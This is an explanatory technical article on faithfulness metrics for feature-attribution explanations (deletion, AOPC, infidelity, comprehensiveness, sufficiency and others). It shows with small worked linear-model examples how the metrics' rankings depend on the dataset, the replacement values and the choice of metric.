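# Metrics for judging feature-attribution explanations and how they depend on the dataset

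## What feature attributions are and why scoring them depends on the data

A feature attribution explains a single prediction by a machine-learning model. It gives each part of the input a number for how much that part contributed to the output. These parts, called features, can be pixels in a photograph, words in a sentence, columns in a table, or steps in a time series. For images, people usually view the numbers as a heatmap laid over the picture.

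A developer can use an attribution to check whether a model relied on a spurious cue when it made a wrong prediction, and a clinician can use one to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. In the United States, a lender that refuses an applicant must state its principal reasons, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed computing those reasons with a form of feature attribution. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) discuss these uses in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* and note that all of them need an attribution that describes the model correctly.

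Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean the same order of features, 0 no relation). To help people choose among methods, researchers have devised attribution metrics, which are rules that take a model, an input and an attribution and score the attribution's quality. But these scores depend on the dataset. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, ran 14 attribution methods on eight image datasets and found that a result on one dataset may not hold on another.

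### A model small enough to check by hand

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, and returns one score for each class it can choose. Take a single class of a very small classifier with four features and the score

f(x) = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + 0x₄.

At x = (1, 1, 1, 1) the score is 7. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the score by 4, x₂ by 2, and x₃ by 1, while setting x₄ to zero doesn't change it. These effects are the same whatever order the features are set to zero in. So the attribution (4, 2, 1, 0) describes this prediction fully. Its entries add up to the difference between the score at x and the score at an all-zero input, a property called completeness.

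Zero is the replacement value here, the number used in place of a removed feature. Many authors call this value a baseline. Other choices include the dataset mean, random noise and, for images, a blur.

### How the main methods get their numbers

The **Gradient** method takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each feature, which is how fast the score would change if the feature moved slightly. For the linear model, this is (4, 2, 1, 0) at every input. The method goes wrong where a model is locally flat. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). The output rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but the derivative at x = 1 is only 0.034, so the feature looks almost irrelevant.

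**Input times Gradient** multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. The entries add up to the score for a linear model without a constant term, but generally not for a nonlinear one. The two methods can disagree even on the linear model. At x = (1, 3, 1, 1), the Gradient is still (4, 2, 1, 0), while Input times Gradient gives (4, 6, 1, 0) and ranks x₂ first.

**Integrated Gradients** starts from a reference input x′, often all zeros, and averages the derivative along the straight line from x′ to x:

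IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

This restores completeness and returns the full 0.993 on the curved example. A feature whose value lies close to the reference gets little credit, whatever its role in the model. **SmoothGrad** averages the Gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added, which removes much of the speckle from image heatmaps.

**DeepLIFT** also uses a reference input. It compares each neuron's activation on the input with its activation on the reference, and passes the difference in output back through the layers so that the input features' contributions add up to that difference.

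The **SHAP** methods compute or approximate the Shapley value, a 1953 rule from cooperative game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. Computing this average directly takes 2^d model evaluations for d features, or over a million for d = 20. KernelSHAP therefore fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs, DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT over several references, and TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact values quickly.

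**LIME** also fits a regression to masked inputs, but it weights them by their similarity to the original, and its coefficients are not in general Shapley values. For images, it masks whole patches of pixels. **Grad-CAM** works only on convolutional networks. It uses gradients to weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, sums them, and enlarges the coarse result to the size of the image. **Occlusion** replaces one patch of the input with a fixed value, records how far the score falls, and repeats this across the input.

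On the linear model at (1, 1, 1, 1), with zero as the reference, all of these methods except Grad-CAM return (4, 2, 1, 0), though LIME does so only with its sparsity penalty switched off. Grad-CAM doesn't apply because the model has no convolutional layer. The methods give different attributions once the model is nonlinear or features interact.

### Why a trained network has no answer key

Even a single interaction between features can leave a model without a unique correct attribution. Sarpong and Commey use f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients splits the credit evenly, (½, ½). With reference (1, 0), only x₂ changes along the path, and the result is (0, 1). Occlusion with zeros gives (1, 1), because setting either feature to zero makes the product zero. All three results are correct, but they describe different comparisons, and nothing in the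 model determines which comparison is the right one.

A deep network contains many such interactions. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid this problem by generating images from known rules, so that the correct heatmap would follow from the rule. This worked only with very simple models, and the results did not resemble those from more complex models and datasets.

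Requiring an attribution method to satisfy axioms such as completeness does not ensure that its attributions are useful. Tomsett and colleagues point out that an attribution that gives every pixel the same score satisfies several of the proposed axioms but is useless. Researchers therefore mostly rely on proxies, in which they change the input in a controlled way and check whether the attribution fits the resulting change in the output.

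### Faithful, plausible, informative

These proxies are supposed to measure faithfulness, how well an attribution reflects what the model uses. People often confuse faithfulness with two other properties.

Suppose that x₄ is the best single predictor of the class in the training data and every expert would name it first, but the linear model gives it weight zero. The attribution (0, 0, 0, 7) would agree with the experts and match the statistics of the dataset, but it would be wrong about the model. An attribution's agreement with people's judgment is called plausibility. How useful a feature is for predicting the label is a property of the data, and Gevaert and colleagues call attribution that measures this usefulness "data-centric", as distinct from "model-centric" attribution. A model can ignore informative features, and an overfitted model can rely on uninformative ones.

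A heatmap that highlights the object looks right, so it is easy to mistake a plausible explanation for one that reflects how the model works. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) describe this as confirmation bias in *Back to the Baseline*. The clearest evidence that plausible heatmaps can mislead comes from guided backpropagation, a variant of the Gradient method that passes back only positive signals. Sarpong and Commey recount an experiment in which its heatmaps looked much the same after the experimenters replaced the network's weights with random numbers, so the heatmaps could not have revealed much about the model. Comparing heatmaps with hand-drawn boxes around the object does not solve this problem, because a network may be relying on the background.

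### What goes into a score

Gevaert and colleagues write a metric as a function M(m, x, e, c) of a model m, an input x, an attribution e and the class c whose score the attribution explains. Most metrics also need a removal rule, which determines what replaces a removed feature and affects the metric's score as much as the other arguments do.

In the earlier linear model at (1, 1, 1, 1), replacing x₁ with zero lowers the output by 4. If the dataset means of the four features are 0.9, 0, 0 and 0, replacing x₁ with its mean lowers the output by only 4 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.4, and x₂ now has the largest effect. A metric that checks whether the top-ranked feature causes the largest drop therefore passes the attribution (4, 2, 1, 0) when features are replaced with zero and fails it when they are replaced with their means. Relative to the mean, the correct attribution is (0.4, 2, 1, 0), so the metric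 partly measures whether it and the attribution method happen to use the same reference.

Picard and colleagues proved a version of this for linear models in general. They used Deletion, a metric that tracks how fast the output falls as features are removed in order of attribution. Input times Gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion are optimal when removed features are replaced with zeros, while Gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal when uniform noise is added instead. The input x = (1, 3, 1, 1) shows why. Zeroing a feature changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, but noise shifts every feature by the same average amount, so only the weights matter.

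### Where the data come in

The number of features limits how many subsets a metric can test. Four features have 16 subsets, so a metric that removes subsets can try them all. A 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels, and the 100 random subsets that Gevaert and colleagues drew for one of their metrics are a tiny fraction of the possible subsets. Changing one pixel also affects a smaller share of a larger image, about 0.1% of a 32 × 32 image but 0.002% of a 224 × 224 one.

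Neighbouring pixels are correlated, so removing one destroys little information if those around it stay intact. The same problem occurs in tables. Suppose x₄ always equals x₁ and a model computes 4·max(x₁, x₄). At the input (1, 1, 1, 1), zeroing either column leaves the output at 4, but zeroing both reduces it to 0. Zeroing only one also creates a combination that never occurs in the data. A network's output on such an off-distribution input may be arbitrary, because training did not constrain it there.

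The *distance from the replacement value* is the 0.9 in the example above. It depends on the dataset's typical values and on how the experimenter normalised them, and it varies between features of the same input.

Some classes stand out by a texture, others by an outline or a patch of colour, and removing pixels damages these features unequally. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Tomsett and colleagues found that every metric's scores depended on the class. The metric may behave differently on two classes, or the attributions may actually be worse for one of them, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) treats this unevenness in the quality of attributions as a property of explanations in its own right.

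Many metrics record the predicted probability instead of the raw score, so the drop they measure depends on how confident the model was before the feature was removed. The logistic function converts the linear model's score of 7 to a probability of 0.999. Removing x₁ lowers the score to 3 and the probability to 0.953, a drop of under 0.05. If we subtract a constant 5 from the model's score, the attribution stays (4, 2, 1, 0), but the same removal lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.12, a drop about sixteen times as large.

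The size of the informative region affects how far a correct attribution can outscore a random one. If one of four features carries the whole score of 7, removing the feature that the correct ranking puts first brings the output to zero, while removing a random feature lowers it by 1.75 on average. If the score is spread evenly over the four features, removing any one of them lowers the output by 1.75, so no attribution can beat a random one, however faithful it is. Real images fall between these cases, depending on how much of the frame the evidence fills.

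These influences are hard to separate in practice because researchers usually change the model when they change the dataset. For example, Gevaert and colleagues trained a small convolutional network for their 28 × 28 images and used the much deeper ResNet-18 for their 224 × 224 images.

### Reliability and validity

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed two terms from psychological testing to describe a good metric. A metric is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A valid metric has to be reliable, but reliability doesn't guarantee validity. For example, in the linear model, a metric that checks whether an attribution's entries add up to f(x) − f(0) is perfectly consistent, but it gives the top score to both (4, 2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 7), even though the second assigns everything to the one feature that has no effect.

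Testing a metric's validity directly would require the correct attributions, which cannot be read from a trained network. Reliability is easier to check because it requires only repeated scoring, and a metric that fails this check is hard to trust, whatever it was meant to measure.

Passing is weaker evidence, partly because faithfulness can mean more than one thing. Take f(x) = 2x₁x₂ + x₃ at (1, 1, 1), where the score is 3, and compare an explanation that names only x₁ with one that names only x₃. Zeroing x₁ lowers the score by 2 and zeroing x₃ lowers it by 1, so a metric based on removal ranks x₁ higher. Keeping only x₁ leaves a score of 0 and keeping only x₃ leaves 1, so a metric based on retention ranks x₃ higher. The two metrics disagree even though both are exact and repeatable. Shanklin and colleagues show that such reversals can occur between any two of three established faithfulness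 metrics. They conclude that better measurement won't resolve the disagreement, because the metrics measure different things, and that the choice of metric has to depend on what the explanation is for. For example, a developer would remove a hospital's watermark to test whether a tumour classifier depends on it, but would keep the watermark and remove everything else to test whether it alone is enough to trigger the diagnosis.

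## Choosing a metric and computing it

Testing whether a model relies on a feature requires a different metric from testing whether that feature contributed twice as much as another. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations in *Unifying VXAI* and sorted their metrics into 41 groups. The best-known faithfulness metrics for feature attributions remove features in the order the attribution ranks them, compare the attribution's values with measured changes in the output, or test only a short list of top features.

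All of these metrics can be computed by hand for the earlier linear model f(x) = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + 0x₄. The input is again (1, 1, 1, 1), where the model's score is 7, and the replacement value is zero. The example compares the correct attribution, (4, 2, 1, 0), with an incorrect one, (1, 2, 4, 0), which swaps the values for x₁ and x₃. The outputs below are raw scores, not probabilities.

### Removing features in order

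Deletion removes features one after another, most relevant first (MoRF), and averages the output over the steps. Write x[k] for the input without its k highest-ranked features and L for the number of steps. Then

MoRF = (1/L) · Σₖ₌₁ᴸ f(x[k]).

A lower value is better, because the score should fall quickly once the features the model uses are removed. The opposite order, least relevant first (LeRF), uses the same formula, but x[−k] is the input without its k lowest-ranked features, and a higher value is better.

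| Attribution | Order | Output after each removal | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 1, 0) | MoRF | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 1.0 |
| (4, 2, 1, 0) | LeRF | 7, 6, 4, 0 | 4.25 |
| (1, 2, 4, 0) | MoRF | 6, 4, 0, 0 | 2.5 |
| (1, 2, 4, 0) | LeRF | 7, 3, 1, 0 | 2.75 |

The degradation score is the LeRF mean minus the MoRF mean, which is 3.25 for the correct attribution and 0.25 for the faulty one. A random order gives both curves an expected mean of 2.625, so its expected degradation score is zero. The faulty attribution is therefore hardly better than chance here, even though two of its four values are exactly right. If we first pass the model's outputs through the logistic function, the degradation scores shrink to 0.20 and 0.05, and the correct attribution's score is 4 times the faulty one's instead of 13 times.

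Most people stop the curves early. Gevaert and colleagues removed at most 15% of the pixels, because an image looks less like the training data as more pixels are removed. On a 224 × 224 image that is still about 7,500 pixels, so they suggest removing pixels in a fixed number of equal steps for large images. When the curves stop early, MoRF tests only the highest-ranked features and LeRF only the lowest-ranked. For example, after a single removal, the attributions (4, 2, 1, 0) and (4, 0, 1, 2) both give a MoRF output of 3, but they give LeRF outputs of 7 and 5.

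The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) averages the drops in the score instead of the scores that remain, and its average includes the unaltered input:

AOPC = (1/(L+1)) · Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [f(x) − f(x[k])].

A higher AOPC is better, and the two attributions score 4.8 and 3.6. AOPC equals L/(L+1) × (f(x) − MoRF), so it ranks attribution methods exactly as MoRF does when the inputs, steps and replacement value are the same. Reporting both therefore gives no more evidence than reporting one.

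Insertion instead starts from an empty input, adds features back with the most relevant first, and averages the output, so higher is better. On the linear model, the correct attribution gives 4, 6, 7, 7, a mean of 6.0, and the faulty one gives 1, 3, 7, 7, a mean of 4.5. Both are exactly 1.75 above the LeRF mean, because putting back the top k features leaves the same input as removing the bottom d − k, where d is the number of features. The averages differ only because insertion includes the complete input and LeRF includes the empty one. With thousands of pixels, this difference becomes negligible. Insertion adds new information only when it stops early or starts from a different background. According to Shanklin and colleagues, its inventors used a different background, inserting pixels into a blurred copy of the image but using zeros for deletion.

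None of these curves takes the other classes into account. Removing some pixels may leave the predicted class's score almost unchanged but raise a competing class's score above it. Gevaert and colleagues therefore propose Minimal Subset, the smallest number of top features whose removal changes the predicted class. Computing it can take as many model runs as there are features.

For images, Iterative Removal of Features (IROF) removes whole segments instead of single pixels, in order of mean attribution. Gevaert and colleagues used a standard segmentation algorithm to cut each image into about 100 segments, which limits the computation to about 100 model runs. The metric suits claims about regions, but it can't detect errors inside a segment. Suppose that x₁ and x₃ form one segment and x₂ and x₄ the other. Both attributions then have segment means of 2.5 and 1, so IROF removes the same segment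 first and gives both a score of 1.0. If x₁ and x₂ form one segment and x₃ and x₄ the other, the correct attribution scores 0.5 and the faulty one 3.0.

### Comparing the values with measured changes

Deletion uses only the order of the features, so it gives the attributions (4, 2, 1, 0) and (100, 2, 1, 0) the same score. Anyone who wants to quote the values themselves needs a metric that depends on them.

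The simplest metric is the single-feature faithfulness correlation. It removes each feature by itself, puts it back, and computes the Pearson correlation between the attributions and the drops in the score. Higher is better. The drops on the linear model are 4, 2, 1 and 0, so the correct attribution gets 1 and the faulty one gets −0.03. The metric tests the whole attribution, but it takes one model run per feature, over 50,000 for a 224 × 224 image, unless the user groups the pixels. It also fails when features can substitute for each other, as in the earlier model 4·max(x₁, x₄), where removing any one feature leaves the score unchanged, so the correlation is undefined.

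Sensitivity-n removes random subsets S of n features together and correlates the sum of their attributions with the drop:

Sensₙ = r( Σᵢ∈S eᵢ , f(x) − f(x without S) ),

where e is the attribution and r is the Pearson correlation over the subsets. With n = 1 and all features included, this is the single-feature correlation. Another metric, faithfulness correlation, uses the same formula at one fixed subset size. On the linear model all six pairs together again give 1 and −0.03, because the effects of the features simply add up. On a nonlinear model the score can change with n, so a result is of little use without it. Gevaert and colleagues drew 100 subsets per image, and because these cover so little of a large image, they also devised a variant that removes random sets of segments.

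Multiplying all the attributions by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change a correlation. The attribution (104, 102, 101, 100) therefore gets a perfect score, even though it assigns 100 to a feature with no effect.

Infidelity compares the actual amounts. It subtracts a random perturbation I from the input, takes the product I·e as the change that the attribution predicts, and averages the squared error:

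INFD = E[ (β · I·e − [f(x) − f(x − I)])² ].

Lower is better. The scaling factor β is the multiplier that makes this error as small as possible:

β = E[ I·e · (f(x) − f(x − I)) ] / E[ (I·e)² ].

The factor β makes attribution methods with different scales comparable. Gevaert and colleagues include it, while Shanklin and colleagues give the formula without it, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose the perturbation I sets one feature at a time to zero on the linear model. The faulty attribution (1, 2, 4, 0) can then be compared with (8, 4, 2, 0), which has the correct proportions but doubles every value. Without β, the faulty attribution has the better (lower) infidelity, 4.5 against 5.25. With β, the doubled attribution gets a perfect 0 and the faulty one gets 3.54. The factor can also hide a serious error. The attribution (−4, −2, −1, 0) has the wrong sign for every feature that matters,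 but β becomes −1 and the infidelity is again 0. A user who includes the factor should therefore check that it is positive.

The choice of perturbation also affects the score. Gevaert and colleagues used 1,000 perturbations per image, in two versions. One removes random square patches, which suits the correlated pixels of images. The other replaces the entire input with noise around zero. If the noise is weak, this second version checks little more than completeness, and (0, 0, 0, 7) nearly passes.

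### Testing a short list

People often reduce an attribution to its top few features. For a list R of these,

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R),
sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone).

High comprehensiveness means the prediction depends on the list. Low sufficiency means the list is enough to sustain the prediction, so a lower score is better despite the name. Both metrics come from work on text, where f is the probability of the predicted class and R is a set of words. That work also averages each metric over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, which takes five model runs per metric.

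With two features on the list, the correct attribution has a comprehensiveness of 6 and a sufficiency of 1, and the faulty one has 3 and 4. Both pairs add up to 7, as they would for any list when the effects of the features are additive, because the score lost by removing the list and the score lost by removing everything else add up to the total. The two metrics can therefore rank two attributions in opposite orders only when features interact. For the same reason, the complete MoRF and LeRF means add up to 5.25 on the linear model whatever the ranking.

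### Stability, concentration and location

Three further metrics often appear alongside these, although none of them tests faithfulness.

Max-sensitivity measures how far an attribution can move when the input changes slightly:

max-sensitivity = max ‖E(x) − E(y)‖ over all inputs y within a distance r of x,

where E is the attribution method. Lower is better. Gevaert and colleagues used r = 0.1 and 50 altered copies per image, and scaled all the attributions to the same length first. The method has to run again on each copy, so a method that takes 1,000 model runs needs 50,000 more for a single image. On the linear model, Gradient and Input times Gradient both return (4, 2, 1, 0) at (1, 1, 1, 1). Gradient stays the same everywhere and gets 0, while an entry of Input times Gradient can move by 0.4, before any scaling, when each feature shifts by up to 0.1. A method that returned (0, 0, 0,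 7) for every input would also get a perfect 0.

Sparseness measures how far an attribution concentrates on a few features. The usual formula is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. With the absolute values sorted from smallest to largest, a₁ to a_d,

G = Σₖ (2k − d − 1) · aₖ / (d · Σₖ aₖ).

The metric is 0 when all values are equal and 1 − 1/d when one of the d features has all the attribution, so its maximum rises with d. The formula doesn't use the model, and it gives the correct and the faulty attribution the same score, 0.46. The attribution (0, 0, 0, 7) gets 0.75, the maximum for four features.

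Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the positive attribution that falls inside a marked region, such as the outline of an object. If the region contains x₁ and x₂, the correct attribution gets 6/7 = 0.86 and the faulty one gets 3/7 = 0.43. If an annotator marks x₄ instead, the correct attribution gets 0 and (0, 0, 0, 7) gets 1. With hand-drawn regions, the metric therefore measures plausibility. The score expected by chance depends on the size of the region.

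| Metric | What it tests | Better | Part tested | Cost per input | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (MoRF), AOPC | Does removing top features lower the score quickly? | MoRF low, AOPC high | Top | L model runs | Any |
| Deletion (LeRF) | Can the model do without the bottom features? | High | Bottom | L model runs | Any |
| Insertion | Do top features restore the score quickly? | High | Top | L model runs | Any |
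| Degradation score | Do the top and bottom features differ in effect? | High | Top and bottom | 2L model runs | Any |
| IROF | Does removing top regions lower the score quickly? | Low | Mostly top | About 100 model runs | Images |
| Single-feature correlation | Do values track the effects of single features? | High | All | One model run per feature | Any |
| Sensitivity-n | Do sums of values track the effects of subsets? | High | All | About 100 model runs | Any |
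| Infidelity | Do values predict the size of changes? | Low | All | About 1,000 model runs | Any |
| Comprehensiveness | Does the prediction depend on the list? | High | Top | One model run per list | Any, mostly text |
| Sufficiency | Is the list enough for the prediction? | Low | Top | One model run per list | Any, mostly text |
| Max-sensitivity | Does the attribution stay the same nearby? | Low | All | About 50 runs of the method | Any |
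| Sparseness | Is the attribution concentrated? | High, if brevity matters | All | None | Any |
| Relevance mass accuracy | Does the attribution lie in the marked region? | High | Positive values | None, but needs a marked region | Mostly images |

Only max-sensitivity requires rerunning the attribution method. An auditor with the heatmaps and access to the model, but not the code that made them, can compute all the other metrics.

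### Why faithfulness metrics can disagree by construction

Two faithfulness metrics can rank the same attributions differently, even on the linear model. The attribution (4, 1, 2, 0) swaps the values of x₂ and x₃, while (2, 4, 1, 0) overrates x₂ and underrates x₁. Infidelity without the scaling factor, again removing one feature at a time, is 0.5 for (4, 1, 2, 0) and 2.0 for (2, 4, 1, 0), so (4, 1, 2, 0) ranks higher. Including the factor does not change the order. Comprehensiveness with two features is 5 for (4, 1, 2, 0) and 6 for (2, 4, 1, 0), so (2, 4, 1, 0) ranks higher. Both rankings are valid, since the values of (4, 1, 2, 0) are closer to the true effects and the top two features of (2, 4, 1, 0) are the right ones.

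Shanklin and colleagues explain such conflicts by writing each metric as three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts in the attribution's favour, and how to combine the results. They rewrote eight metrics in this form without changing any ranking. For both comprehensiveness and AOPC, a drop in the model's score is favourable, and the two differ only in which sets of features they remove. For infidelity, a small prediction error is favourable, and for sufficiency, a high score on the remaining features is.

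It has been proved that the rankings given by infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can reverse each other. The proof is a single example, a model with four features, each on or off. The model's output is 20 with all four on, and switching off x₁, x₂, x₃ or x₄ alone lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. With only two features on, the output is 1 for x₁ and x₂, 7 for x₂ and x₃, 6 for x₃ and x₄, and 5 for x₁ and x₄. With one or none on, it is 0. The table gives the three metrics' scores for three attributions and adds the deletion and degradation scores that follow from the same model.

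| Attribution | Infidelity (low) | Sufficiency, top 2 (low) | Comprehensiveness, top 2 (high) | MoRF (low) | Degradation (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 | **3.5** | **1.5** |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** | 4.75 | 1.0 |

Each attribution scores best on at least one metric. Shanklin and colleagues leave out the scaling factor, but including it changes the two nonzero infidelities to 24.1 and 27.5 and leaves all the reversals in place. The deletion column shows that even metrics with the same purpose can conflict. Deletion and comprehensiveness both reward a drop in the model's output when top features are removed, yet deletion ranks (12, 3, 2, 1) first and comprehensiveness ranks it last. Deletion also counts the step at which only x₁ is missing, which lowers the output by 12 points. When comprehensiveness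 is reported for a single list length, the choice of length can therefore decide the result.

Every score in this example is exact, so measurement error can't explain the reversals. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the metrics share one concept of faithfulness, since all of them measure whether an explanation is accurate about the model's outputs. But they also argue that accuracy requires a definite claim, and an attribution doesn't come with one. People can read the same four numbers as a prediction of how the output will change, as a ranking, or as a way to pick out the top two features.

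This account convincingly explains why metrics can conflict, but not how often they do on trained networks, which researchers have examined by correlating the scores of different metrics. Some conflicts in practice also have other causes. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement value is part of the claim or part of the measurement. Two runs of Sensitivity-n with 100 subsets each can disagree through sampling noise alone, so it makes sense to repeat a metric with more samples before concluding that two metrics measure different things.

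Evaluators are advised to choose a metric that fits the use and to report the reasons for their choice. A developer who wants to know whether a model depends on a suspicious feature needs comprehensiveness or deletion. A clinician who sees only the highlighted part of a scan needs sufficiency, and someone who uses a heatmap to dismiss regions as irrelevant needs LeRF. If a report presents the attribution values as contributions, infidelity without the scaling factor comes closest to testing that claim.

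Shanklin and colleagues apply the advice to credit refusals, using the Wells Fargo procedure, which computes the principal reasons with Shapley values by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile. The official interpretation of the rules gives the example of comparing an applicant with those at or slightly above the passing score, and a refusal notice should show applicants where they fell short. Both points support using a reference near the approval threshold, but the bank's researchers illustrated their procedure with a profile at a favourable 75th percentile.

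It is harder to decide how to treat interactions between features. In one example, a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. A past delinquency adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value assigns 2 to each of the interacting features, so a notice with two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting the credit history alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons.

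Comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank the two possible notices in opposite order. With the approved profile as the replacement, the applicant's total is 9.5. For the delinquency and the inquiries, comprehensiveness is 5.5 and sufficiency is 4. For the credit history and the delinquency, they are 7 and 6.5. The notice that names the credit history therefore scores better on comprehensiveness, and the one that the Shapley values select scores better on sufficiency. Comprehensiveness fits the aim of helping applicants find errors worth correcting. But Shanklin and colleagues point out that the effects of single corrections can also mislead. If a penalty applies whenever either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so neither is counted as contributing. Their method narrowed the choice of reference but left the treatment of such interactions to the lender's judgment,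 which the lender would at least have to state.

### Names, settings and software

A metric's name is a poor guide to what it measures. Subhash and colleagues found that papers use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. Sensitivity-n, for example, measures faithfulness and should be high, while max-sensitivity measures stability and should be low.

Metric names and scoring directions also vary in software. Quantus, an open-source Python toolkit (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2023), implements more than 35 metrics in six categories: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic properties. Its Sufficiency metric measures whether inputs with similar explanations receive the same predicted label, and is unrelated to the approach of keeping only the top words of a text. The single-feature correlation is called Faithfulness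 Estimate. For IROF, Quantus computes the area over the curve, so higher is better, whereas Gevaert and colleagues average the outputs themselves, so lower is better.

A user supplies a model, inputs, labels, and either precomputed attributions or a function that computes them. Max-sensitivity and the other robustness metrics need the function. Another setting controls whether the model's outputs pass through a softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities. The developers warn that the original authors have not verified the implementations, and they ask users to note the version number. They also count each configuration of a metric as a separate metric.

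A single faithfulness score may give little information, as Quantus's tutorial shows. It applies several faithfulness metrics to the same Integrated Gradients attributions for a handful of photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. Faithfulness Correlation lies between −0.22 and 0.22, Faithfulness Estimate is negative for 19 of 20 attributions, and all 20 pass a third metric, Monotonicity. The saved output lists 17 images but 20 scores, so these numbers are only an illustration. The correlations are probably weak partly because each random subset contained only 224 pixels, under half a percent of the image.

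The same software warns that taking absolute values of attributions, or normalising them, can distort the result. For example, the model 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − 3x₄ has a score of 4 at (1, 1, 1, 1), and the correct attribution is (4, 2, 1, −3). Ranking the features by signed value puts x₄ last, which gives outputs of 0, −2, −3, 0 and a MoRF mean of −1.25. Ranking them by absolute value puts x₄ second, which gives outputs of 0, 3, 1, 0 and a mean of 1.0. The choice depends on whether the claim is about which features support the prediction (signed values) or which features affect it in either direction (absolute values).

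It is worth testing an unfamiliar implementation on the four-feature linear model, with zero as the replacement value, before using it on a real network. Deletion in MoRF order should return 1.0 for (4, 2, 1, 0) and 2.5 for (1, 2, 4, 0). If the results are 4.8 and 3.6, the software computes AOPC. Values between 0 and 1 suggest it has converted the scores to probabilities.

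## Choosing how features are removed

A badly chosen replacement value can spoil a perturbation-based metric by leaving the feature's information in place. A grey pixel close to the mean colour hardly changes when the mean replaces it, and blurring an edge does not remove it. The model's output then barely changes, whether or not the model uses those pixels.

Replacing features also creates an off-distribution input, so the output may change because the image is strange and not because a feature is missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and the accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.53%. The remaining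 pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to recognise the classes, and much of the original network's drop in accuracy probably came from never having seen such images.

### A replacement value that reverses a ranking

The replacement value can also change which attribution method scores best. At x = (0, 1, 1, 1), the linear model 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + 0x₄ outputs 3. Gradient returns (4, 2, 1, 0), while Input times Gradient returns (0, 2, 1, 0) because x₁ is zero. The table gives their deletion scores, where a lower mean is better.

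| Replacement | Attribution method | Order of removal | Output after each removal | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gradient | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 1.0 |
| 0 | Input times Gradient | x₂, x₃, x₁, x₄ | 1, 0, 0, 0 | **0.25** |
| −1 | Gradient | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | −1, −5, −7, −7 | **−5.0** |
| −1 | Input times Gradient | x₂, x₃, x₁, x₄ | −1, −3, −7, −7 | −4.5 |

When removed features are replaced with zero, Gradient's first step has no effect because the feature it removes is already zero. When they are replaced with −1, the same step lowers the score by 4. Input times Gradient gives x₁ and x₄ the same value, and the table shows the result of removing x₁ first. With −1 as the replacement, removing x₄ first would worsen the mean for Input times Gradient to −3.5, so Gradient does better in either order.

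The reversal follows from a short calculation. Replacing feature i with the value cᵢ lowers a linear model's score by wᵢ(xᵢ − cᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight. A feature removed at step k stays out for all the remaining steps, so with d features its drop Δₖ counts d − k + 1 times:

mean output = f(x) − (1/d) · Σₖ (d − k + 1) · Δₖ.

The mean is lowest when the largest drops come first, so the best ranking sorts features by wᵢ(xᵢ − cᵢ). When c = 0, this is the order that Input times Gradient gives.

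Picard and colleagues use this argument to prove which methods are optimal on linear models. Their result for zeros is sound, but their proof for uniform noise has a sign error. They add noise between 0 and 1, which raises each feature by 0.5 on average, so altering a feature with a positive weight raises the expected output. Ranking the features by weight then gives the worst deletion score, not the best. At (0, 1, 1, 1), Gradient gets an expected mean of 6.0 and Input times Gradient gets 5.375. Gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal if the noise lowers the features on average, as noise between −1 and 0 does. If the noise averages zero, the expected output of a linear model doesn't change, so deletion can't separate any two methods. The paper's broader claim that the optimal method depends on the replacement still holds, as the table shows.

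### Which replacement suits which data

Replacing pixels with a constant such as black suits images that already have a black background, like the handwritten digits in MNIST, because an erased part of a stroke then resembles ordinary background. But this can't remove features that are already black, such as the hole that helps to distinguish a 0 from an 8. In a colour photograph, a black patch may resemble a dark object, which can favour some classes over others.

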